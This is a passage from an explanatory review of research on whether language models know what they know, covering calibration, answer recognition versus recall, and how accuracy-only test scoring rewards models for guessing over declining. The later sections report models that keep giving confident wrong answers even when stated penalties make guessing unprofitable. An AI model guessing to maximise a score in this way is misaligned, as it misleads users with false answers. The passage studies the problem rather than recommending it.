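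In the first experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that the models couldn't solve the task first. Every model was overconfident on average, although the researchers warned in the prompt that a failure would be very costly. Most models still ranked tasks by their chance of success better than random guessing would (an AUROC above 0.5). More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. The least capable Claude models had a low AUROC, and most Claude models had a lower one than several Llama and GPT models.

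The second experiment offered each model nine contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. A correct program earned a dollar and an incorrect one cost a dollar. Each model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Their ability to tell which tasks they could do hardly improved. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, but they overestimated those chances.

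The choice of tasks limits what this experiment can show about self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that the original models had either all solved or all failed. A model could therefore have chosen perfectly by recognising which tasks were hard for models in general.

In the third experiment, ten models tried to fix bugs in real software over as many as 70 steps and estimated their chance of success after each one. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Models with reasoning switched on estimated their chances no better than the others, and sometimes worse. This differs from Yoon and colleagues' result, but their models mostly judged an answer they had just reached, whereas these models had to forecast the outcome of unfinished work.

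### Differences between model families

The trend with size is clearest within a single family. Fu and colleagues' series is one example. In another, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters checked its own answers better than one with 1.5 billion. But an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was less reliable than others of similar size. Even models from one company don't always follow the trend. In the medical test, AUROC was 0.919 for GPT-5, 0.873 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.786 for the larger GPT-4.1 mini and 0.644 for GPT-5 nano.

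How researchers measure confidence can also create or hide a trend with model size. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) compares how often a model hedges in its reasoning with how often it checks its work. The AUROC of this measure rose from 0.77 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.84 for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found no such trend across five models, though accuracy fell steadily as the models got smaller. It used the best-performing measure for each model and dataset, which could hide a disadvantage that small models have on any one measure. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence varied less with size than did models' ratings of their own ability, understanding and effort, so studies that rely on stated confidence may miss some of the change.

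Researchers have found overconfidence, and a loss of calibration after preference training, in models from several developers. However, the charts for GPT-4 and the early RLHF model come from 2022 and 2023, and companies have changed their training since. The evidence that a calibration reward helps comes mostly from Qwen2.5 models, which are easy to obtain and retrain. The best evidence on frontier models ends in late 2025. At that point, Park and colleagues had shown with small models that training a model to judge its knowledge could make up for a very large difference in size.

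## Why a model can recognise an answer it does not produce

A model's judgement of its own answer is useful only if it adds information beyond what led the model to give that answer. Kadavath and colleagues thought their models' success at such judgements fitted the intuition that verifying an answer is often easier than producing one. But later researchers found that some models reject right answers they have just given, while others rank the right answer above every wrong one but never give it.

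### Why checking might be easier

Finding the two prime factors of a large number can take a very long time, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. Checking is easier because it is a different and much shorter calculation. Many maths problems are similar, since one can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation.

There is no such shortcut for checking facts. A model without access to documents can check that Canberra is the capital of Australia only by using what it has stored about the two places, which is also what it needs to produce the answer. But putting "Canberra" in the prompt gives the model a cue, so it can draw on what it has learned about Canberra as well as what it has learned about Australia. Recognition should therefore be more accurate than recall mainly when this cue brings out information that the question alone doesn't. How well a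 model recognises the right answer also depends on the wrong answers offered, since Tokyo is easier to reject than Sydney.

The advantage may also depend on how often a fact appeared in the model's training data. Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts and found that the models were better at checking answers than producing them only within a certain range of exposures to a fact. Song and colleagues had earlier found no such gap for a Qwen2 model on Natural Questions, a set of real factual questions. Many of those facts may have appeared in that model's training data often enough for it to produce them.

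Some differences between the scores a model gives an answer when producing it and when checking it are harmless, because several right answers have to split the output probability, while a checker can accept them all. *RankAlign* (2025) measures the gap by correlating the two scores over many possible answers, so it treats any disagreement as a fault. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives the counterexample of "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which can both be right although the first is more common.

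### Answers and verdicts that disagree

Two studies in 2023 challenged the assumption that a model that can produce good answers can also recognise them. One of them, *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023), compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue or summarising an article. In one version of each task, the models and people wrote responses, and paid workers judged whether these were acceptable. In the other, they had to pick the right response from several options. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model did better than people at writing but worse at picking. Both models did so on 7 sets. GPT-4 picked the right summary 100% of the time when the wrong options were unrelated to the article but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people's accuracy stayed high.

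The models also often made mistakes about text they had written themselves. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. West and colleagues suggest that training directly rewards a model for reproducing text, but rewards understanding only where it helps the model do that.

These results don't show that the models were worse at recognising answers than at producing them, because a model can do worse than people at choosing an answer and still choose better than it writes. The two versions also differed in difficulty, since many responses to a dialogue are acceptable but only one option counted as right. Most of the tasks supplied a text or situation to work from, so they provide little evidence about recall of stored facts.

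Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, compared models' answers with their verdicts on those answers. They report that in September 2023 ChatGPT correctly gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. A model that always replied "True" to its own answers would appear perfectly consistent, so for trivia the researchers had a model write one correct and one misleading answer to each question. They then showed it both answers in random order and asked which was right. Choosing at random would match the model's original labels half the time.

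GPT-4's verdicts matched its labels on 95.3% of trivia questions, but on 75.6% of addition and subtraction problems. For Alpaca-30B, a much weaker open model, the figures were 79.9% and 53.9%. Both models therefore contradicted themselves much less often on stored facts than on arithmetic, at least when the model had chosen the wrong answer itself.

A model can agree with itself and still be wrong, for example by naming Sydney as the capital of Australia and then confirming it. But if it rejects its own answer, either the answer or the verdict must be wrong. Li and colleagues used this to improve Alpaca without any answers marked right or wrong, by training it only on cases where its answers and verdicts agreed. This raised consistency over six tasks from 60% to about 93% and made both its answers and its verdicts more accurate, so each ability evidently helped improve the other.

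### Choosing among a model's own answers

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, measured producing and recognising answers on the same scale. They sampled several answers to each question from a model and measured how often a randomly chosen one was right. They then showed the model all of its answers to the question and had it pick the best. If a model recognises right answers better than it produces them, its choices should be right more often than the random ones. The table gives some of the trivia results.

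| Model | Random answer right | Chosen answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.1% | 20.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 53.2% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.9% | 80.1% |

The tests covered trivia, maths, common misconceptions and following instructions. In 54 of the 56, the models' choices were not significantly better than random. The two exceptions were Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 on trivia. The smallest model in the table did much worse than random. Poor recognition alone can't explain this, because choosing at random would have scored about 37%. The model may have had trouble with the format, and when a model didn't pick a valid option, the researchers gave it the score of its worst answer.

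Better choices could also help only on questions where the model had given both right and wrong answers. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model's samples are all right on 60, all wrong on 30, and evenly split between right and wrong on 10. A random choice would be right 65% of the time, and even a perfect judge would be right only 70% of the time. The small gains in the table are therefore compatible with fairly good recognition.

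Jiang and colleagues confirmed that the wrong options matter. When they replaced a model's wrong trivia answers with right answers to other questions, the model chose much better than random. They also tested two Flan models, whose original training involved filling gaps in text instead of only predicting the next word. These models gained 5.8 and 4.2 percentage points on trivia. Learning to predict the next word might therefore favour producing over recognising, although the Flan models differ from the others in several ways.

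### Rejecting answers versus choosing between them

The 2022 result seems to conflict with these findings because it measured something different. Kadavath and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on all its answers with its accuracy on the answers it accepted, so the model could improve its score by rejecting answers. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the model had to choose an answer to every question.

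Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and gives the same answer every time it is asked a given question. If it accepts 45 of its right answers and 15 of its wrong ones, its accuracy on accepted answers is 45/60, or 75%. The first method would show a gain of 25 points. The second would show no gain, because the model has only one answer to choose from for each question. A model can do well under the first method by recognising which questions are hard for it, but to do well under the second it has to tell apart different answers to the same question.

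The 2022 claim that checking improves *faster* than producing is less certain, because the gain from rejecting answers also depends on a model's starting accuracy. Other studies offer some support. Jiang and colleagues found that stronger models tended to gain slightly more from choosing. *UQ* (2025), which tests models on questions that nobody has solved, reports that models' ability to validate answers to hard questions grew faster than their ability to produce them. However, this trend was noisier with more models and did not hold across model families. For example, OpenAI's o3 was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at validating answers but worse at producing them.

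### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A model's verdict may also fail to use everything that its hidden states contain. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this with a definition of knowledge based on ranking. For each question, they take every pair made up of a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and calculate

K = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher score) / (all pairs)

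An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its hidden states. Both scores come from the same model. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than any external score, by more than chance would explain. K resembles AUROC but compares only answers to the same question, so a score can't do well by detecting which questions are easy.

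One of their example questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. The table shows how three scores from Gemma 2 9B ranked six answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
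| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs, and K is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. By token probability, "Volvo" scores higher than three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. By P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" scores higher than two. The tie doesn't count, so K is 5/8. Only the probe on the hidden states scores both right answers above all the wrong ones, which makes K equal to 1.

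By this definition, Gemma knows the answer perfectly. But even the probe gives the top answer less than a 50% chance of being right, and it scores "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group". A perfect ranking doesn't show whether the top answer is right, so K measures whether a model knows the answer but not whether it knows that it does.

The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Gemma and two other open models, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters. If the right answer from the dataset wasn't among a model's samples, they added it. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, using one right and one wrong answer to each. This made it harder for the probe to succeed by learning which questions a model gets wrong.

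The probe had the highest average K for every model and type of question. On average, it beat the best external score by 40% in relative terms, with a lead of 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so even without a probe, these models recognised right answers better than their output probabilities would suggest.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer, but when it was added to the sampled answers, the probe ranked it above every wrong one. This share fell to 7.2% when counting only questions where the right answer also had a probability below 1%.

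The probe may have ranked the added answers highly partly because of their style. In training, its right answers always matched the dataset's wording, while its wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which can produce odd text. The added answers also came from the dataset. A useful control would be to add a *wrong* answer from the same dataset and see how often the probe ranks it first. Researchers could also train a probe on another model's hidden states to test whether the ability to rank the answers is specific to the model that failed to produce them.

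Hidden knowledge is also hard to use. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Sampling 1,000 answers and keeping the one the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the samples whenever it was missing would have raised accuracy to 32.0%, but doing so requires already knowing the answer.

### Stored, recalled and recovered by reasoning

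Calderon and colleagues studied a similar gap without looking inside the models, which let them include leading commercial ones. One of their facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To count this fact as stored, the researchers showed the model the band's Wikipedia article up to Paterson's name. Most of its eight responses then had to be right, either when it continued the sentence or when it answered a question. They counted the fact as recalled only if most responses were also right on each of four questions asked without the article. Two questions asked for the bassist, and two asked for the band.

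They then sorted the facts by whether each model had stored them, and whether it could recall them immediately or only after reasoning. The table gives the share of facts in each group for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Not stored | Stored, never recalled | Recalled only after reasoning | Recalled immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% |
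| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |

The small remainder consists of facts that a model answered after reasoning but didn't seem to have stored. In the two strongest models, failed recall was far more common than missing knowledge.

Calderon and colleagues' figures for the Gemma models suggest that larger models store more facts and also recall a larger share of them. Counting answers given after reasoning, the smallest Gemma recalled about 10% of the facts it had stored, and the largest about 59%. Calderon and colleagues conclude instead that greater size doesn't necessarily improve recall. Failed recall did become a larger share of the total, but mainly because the larger model had stored so many more facts.

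The definitions also make the gap look wide, because a fact counts as stored with one success but as recalled only with four. In the larger models, 40% to 50% of the failures without reasoning occurred only on the reversed questions, so the models could recall many of these "lost" facts when the question followed the order of the article.

Models trained to reason used reasoning to recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall immediately. This may seem odd, because naming a bassist requires no chain of deductions. Reasoning also made these models more consistently right, which more varied guessing can't explain, since variety only makes it more likely that one of the guesses is right. Gemma, which reasoned only because it was prompted to, became less consistent.

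How much a model can recall depends partly on how well it reasons. Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mostly helps models find facts they have stored, since it recovered at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning brings out answers to simple factual questions that a model would otherwise almost never give, but that false statements the model made up while reasoning made a false final answer more likely. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models don't by default reason in the way that best brings out stored facts, and that training with rewards can improve this.

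### Reversed questions

Models that learn a fact in one direction often can't answer a question that reverses it, a failure known as the reversal curse. GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of the questions in the original direction about facts it had stored, and 74% of the reversed ones. The difference disappeared when the 13 models tested chose from four options, and nine of them did better on the reversed questions.

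Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the link in both directions but failed to recall it in one. A simpler explanation is that the models had learned it only from the band to its bassist. Once "Love and Money" appears as an option, a model can start from the band and check whether its bassist was Bobby Paterson, without needing a link from Paterson to the band. A proposed answer can supply a missing cue in this way, which could explain recognition without recall more generally.

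Elimination may also help the model recognise the answer. The options for the reversed question about Paterson include Friends Again, which the model can rule out because the question names it as the other musicians' former band. A cleaner test would use a separate true/false question for each band, with the wrong bands drawn from the same city and period as the right one.

### Three meanings of "I know"

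The right answer to a question such as "do you know who formed Love and Money?" can therefore depend on whether "know" means recalling the answer immediately, recalling it after reasoning, or recognising it. GPT-5 could recall 62% of the facts immediately, and 83% if it could reason first. It had stored 95%, and it might recognise some of the stored facts that it could never recall.

Some experiments on self-knowledge test judgements about producing an answer, as P(IK) does, while others test judgements about recognising one, as Hart's recognition test does. In Park and colleagues' experiments, a Yes would have counted as overconfidence if the model had stored the fact but failed to produce it. Some of the overconfidence in such experiments may be an accurate judgement that the fact is stored, scored as a prediction that the model will produce it.

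Researchers could test this by sorting the questions a model gets wrong by whether it has stored the relevant fact, before looking at its self-reports. If the model replies Yes more often for stored facts than for missing ones, even among equally popular subjects, its judgement partly reflects whether the fact is stored. If the difference disappears when popularity is held equal, familiarity with the subject is the better explanation.

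The distinction also matters for deciding when to reason, which Calderon and colleagues describe as itself a metacognitive problem. To avoid unnecessary reasoning without losing answers, a model has to distinguish facts it can recall immediately, facts it can recall by reasoning, and facts it can't recall however long it reasons. Knowing that a fact is stored isn't enough, because reasoning failed to recover more than a third of the stored facts that GPT-5 couldn't recall immediately.

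## Does hallucination come from missing self-knowledge or from incentives to guess?

A model that can't recall a fact could still decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

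The model may have had no usable sign that it didn't know the date, or it may have had one but learned in training to guess anyway. The three different dates slightly favour the second explanation, because they show that the model's probability was spread over several days. But the model may not be able to act on that spread, even though researchers can see it by sampling.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, mainly blame incentives. They argue that pretraining, in which a base model learns to predict text, produces false statements even if all the training text is true, and that these falsehoods persist through post-training because the usual tests reward guessing.

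### Errors from error-free text

The pretraining argument compares writing true statements with a task that seems easier, judging whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. In the judging test, half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if the probability that it would write it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

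err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the judging test that it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the accepted statements occur in the training text and how often the model writes them.

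The reasoning behind the bound is short:

1. Suppose the model wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of the errors in E. It writes each of them with a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes one of them with a total probability of at least *f*.
2. Now take the valid statements that it wrongly rejects. Their share of the training text differs by at most δ from the probability that the model writes something it would reject.
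3. Whatever it writes but would reject is either an error or a valid statement. Each valid statement of this kind has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they add at most |V|/|E|.
4. Each kind of mistake concerns half of the test. Twice the misclassification rate is therefore at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the bound.

Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. Nakkiran and colleagues give much the same explanation for why base models are calibrated.

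For example, if someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can't tell the right date from a wrong one, so err_iiv is about one half. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The bound is then 1 − 2/364 − δ, or about 99.5% if δ is negligible. This is consistent with random guessing, which would be wrong 99.7% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays a model has never seen using an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of a sample that appears exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 of the 100 birds someone spots belong to species they have seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could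 memorise every birthday that appears once and still make these errors, because those birthdays are only used to estimate how many others are missing.

The 20% figure is an approximation for very large datasets. The full bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to the estimated rate, so the bound can't be made much stronger in this setting.

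Some errors don't come from missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The company's reasoning model, R1, answered correctly by spelling the word out. Kalai and colleagues suggest that V3 had trouble because models process text as tokens instead of single letters.

None of this shows that a base model lacks self-knowledge. A model that can't tell whether someone was born on 3 July or 15 June might still represent that it doesn't know the date. If the training text nearly always continues "was born on" with a date, the best prediction is a date, however little the model knows about the person.

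The bound also doesn't make hallucination inevitable in an assistant. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers from a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it has a large δ because its output is nothing like ordinary text. This kind of miscalibration is harmless, because an assistant could write "I don't know" far more often than people do and still state well-calibrated confidence in the answers it gives.

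### The cost of a guess

Post-training could teach a model to write "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of marking tests discourages this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns none, then an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. Even guessing someone's birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for declining to answer.

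"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a passable answer that contains false statements.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The average score for answering is then

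p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Average score if *p* = 60% | If *p* = 80% | If *p* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
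| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school exams. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in each question of the main tests of maths, coding and general knowledge, instead of adding more tests of hallucination. Stating the penalty lets the same model guess more freely when the penalty is low and abstain more often when it is high, without having to infer how cautious the examiner wants it to be.

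### Why better marks need self-knowledge

The scoring argument is about how a model responds when it is uncertain, so it depends on the model having some internal measure of uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues cite Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 results, among others, as evidence that models' outputs and hidden states contain information about whether an answer is right.

Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right, and each error costs 3 points. If it answers everything, it scores 60 − 3 × 40 = −60. What it can gain by holding back depends on how well it can tell the questions apart:

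- If every question looks the same to it, the best it can do is decline them all and score 0.
- If it can pick out 50 questions on which it is right 90% of the time, it answers those and scores 45 − 3 × 5 = 30.
- If it can tell exactly which answers are right, it scores 60.

Changing how answers are scored can therefore stop a model with no self-knowledge from making false statements, but only by stopping it from answering at all. To keep its right answers while withholding the wrong ones, the model needs discrimination, the ability to tell which of its answers are likely to be right.

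Penalties also can't prevent errors that the model has no internal sign of. If its hidden states don't distinguish a familiar falsehood from a fact, the model will state the falsehood even when an error loses nine points. It will also answer wrongly despite the penalty if a well-known name switches off the refusal, as Karpathy's did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Incentives are a poor explanation of these errors, though they explain errors like the birthdays well, where the model's own answers disagree.

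### Changing only the instructions

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. They call a question with stated marks an "open rubric" question and add an experiment with four frontier models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5).

Kalai and colleagues gave four models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA and told them that declining would earn 0, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. This gives the same incentives as deducting 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer when a right answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0. The models declined more often as the credit for declining rose, so they could adjust to some extent. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by declining every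 question.

If R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and L the penalty, a negative score means that R is less than L × W, or

R / (R + W) < L / (1 + L) = t

At a penalty of 3, the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%, but fewer than 75% of the answers each model chose to give were right. The models still guessed too much even though the stated rule had removed the reward for guessing. They may have overestimated their chances, or a habit from training may have outweighed the instructions. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it recorded the models' answers but not their confidence in them.

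Kalai and colleagues also had each model answer every question twice, judge whether its two answers agreed, and decline if they didn't. With no penalty, the model picked the better answer instead of declining. This improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, which suggests that disagreement between answers was a sign of likely error that the models didn't use when they answered once. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, even declining at random would have helped, since it moves a negative score toward zero, so the gains at lower penalties are better evidence.

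When the questions didn't state any marks, the same check reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy alone would reject it. SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models show the same trade-off. o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

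### Changing only the reward

Researchers can't learn from instructions how years of testing for accuracy have affected a model's behavior. They have to train the same model with different rewards. Damani and colleagues came close to this by comparing two rewards. When they rewarded only correctness, the model stopped expressing doubt but retained much of the information underlying that doubt, as the incentive account predicts.

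The result is limited as evidence about hallucination because Damani and colleagues measured what the model said about its answers, not whether it would have withheld a doubtful answer. Park and colleagues' reward is closer to the proposed marking rule because it amounts to a threshold of 50%. But in their larger models it also improved the ranking of questions by confidence, so the training seems to have changed what the models could detect as well as how readily they admitted doubt.

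Researchers could measure the two effects separately by training probes on a model's hidden states before and after changing its reward. If false answers became rarer while the probes' AUROC stayed the same, the model would have learned to use information about its uncertainty that it already had. If the AUROC also rose, missing self-knowledge would have been part of the problem.

### How often current models guess

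Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from an independent firm, gives recent figures for guessing. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it doesn't get right, which is usually much higher than the share of its answers that are false. The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an error subtracts one point.

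The leading models' rates differ greatly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's newest models, at their maximum effort settings. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

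The most cautious model does not score best under every marking rule. In the table, the shares of wrong answers, Opus's accuracy and the last two columns are calculated from the published figures, assuming the models would give the same answers whatever the penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
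| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 13 | −91 |

Opus ranks first of the three by accuracy, Carbon by the published net score, and Argon when the score deducts nine points for an error. A company that wanted to lead an accuracy ranking would have reason to prefer Opus's behaviour, as Kalai and colleagues argue.

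Argon's 4% is less certain than it looks, because Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% on the previous version of the test. The firm removed "saturated" questions from the test in October, presumably those that most models could already answer. Removing them should have little effect on how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, and GPT-6 Astra's rate moved only from 51% to 50%. Argon was still far more cautious than Astra on both versions.

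Other figures called hallucination rates are not comparable with these. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. Artificial Analysis' figure for the same model was about 50%.

Hallucination rates can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. If GPT-6 Astra had declined more questions at random, it would have lost many right answers too, so it must have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. This suggests that much of the older model's guessing was avoidable, although the models may differ in how well they can detect whether they know an answer, as well as in how they were rewarded.

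### Why a low rate is not enough

A model can have a low hallucination rate without any self-knowledge. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines 90 at random. Of the ten it answers, about six are right and four are wrong. Its hallucination rate is then about 4%, because it gave wrong answers to four of the 94 questions it didn't get right. A model that declined everything would have a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis lists for the earlier version of the test, at 1%. Its name suggests that it has about a billion parameters, and such a small model is unlikely to have the best knowledge of its own limits.

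A low rate means more when accuracy is high. Out of every 100 questions, Argon gets about 48 right and 2 wrong, and leaves about 50 unanswered or only partly answered. If it had chosen those 50 at random, it would have got about 96% of them right if it had tried to answer them fully. The highest accuracy of any model on the test at that time was 68%, so Argon must not have chosen them at random. The same argument works with the 15% rate from the earlier version.

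How selective Argon was depends on how many questions it would have got right if forced to answer them all. If that was 60%, then out of every 100 questions it held back 12 of the 60 right answers (20%) and about 38 of the 40 wrong ones (95%). Counting each answer as a Yes gives a d′ of about 2.5, compared with less than 1 for the frontier models that Park and colleagues tested in late 2025. Part of the difference probably comes from the method. Argon could reason about each question and inspect its answer before deciding, while Park and colleagues asked for the self-report in a separate conversation. The two tests also used different questions.

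Even this would be evidence that Argon can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong, but not necessarily that it has privileged knowledge of itself, since it might be declining questions that are hard for every model. The distinction hardly matters to a user who wants fewer false answers.

### Objections to the incentive account

One objection is that better marks can't solve the problem because hallucination is mathematically unavoidable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, defend this view with a diagonal argument, a method that goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor:

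1. List all the models in some class as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. Define the correct answer to input sᵢ as something other than what model hᵢ outputs.
3. Every model on the list then gives an incorrect output for at least one input.

This argument proves only a limited amount about hallucination, because its "correct" answers are defined solely to make the models fail. It can't be used to estimate how often a model will misstate a birthday. It also counts "I don't know" as a failure, because that isn't the defined answer either. Mohsin and colleagues also use undecidable problems, such as whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. No model can answer all of these correctly, but their proof requires the model to reply yes or no, which rules out "I don't know".

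OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, accepts that no model will ever be 100% accurate, because some questions have no available answer. But it denies that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. The two sides mostly disagree about whether declining counts as a failure. Mohsin and colleagues also accept part of the incentive account, since they list tests that reward confident fabrication as one of four sources of hallucination.

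A more serious difficulty is that the link between public tests and models' behaviour is indirect. Kalai and colleagues show that accuracy tests favour guessing, and they argue that developers use scores on these tests to choose data, methods and models. They don't show how much of any model's guessing results from those choices. Other parts of training could also encourage guessing, for example if human raters prefer a confident answer to an honest refusal.

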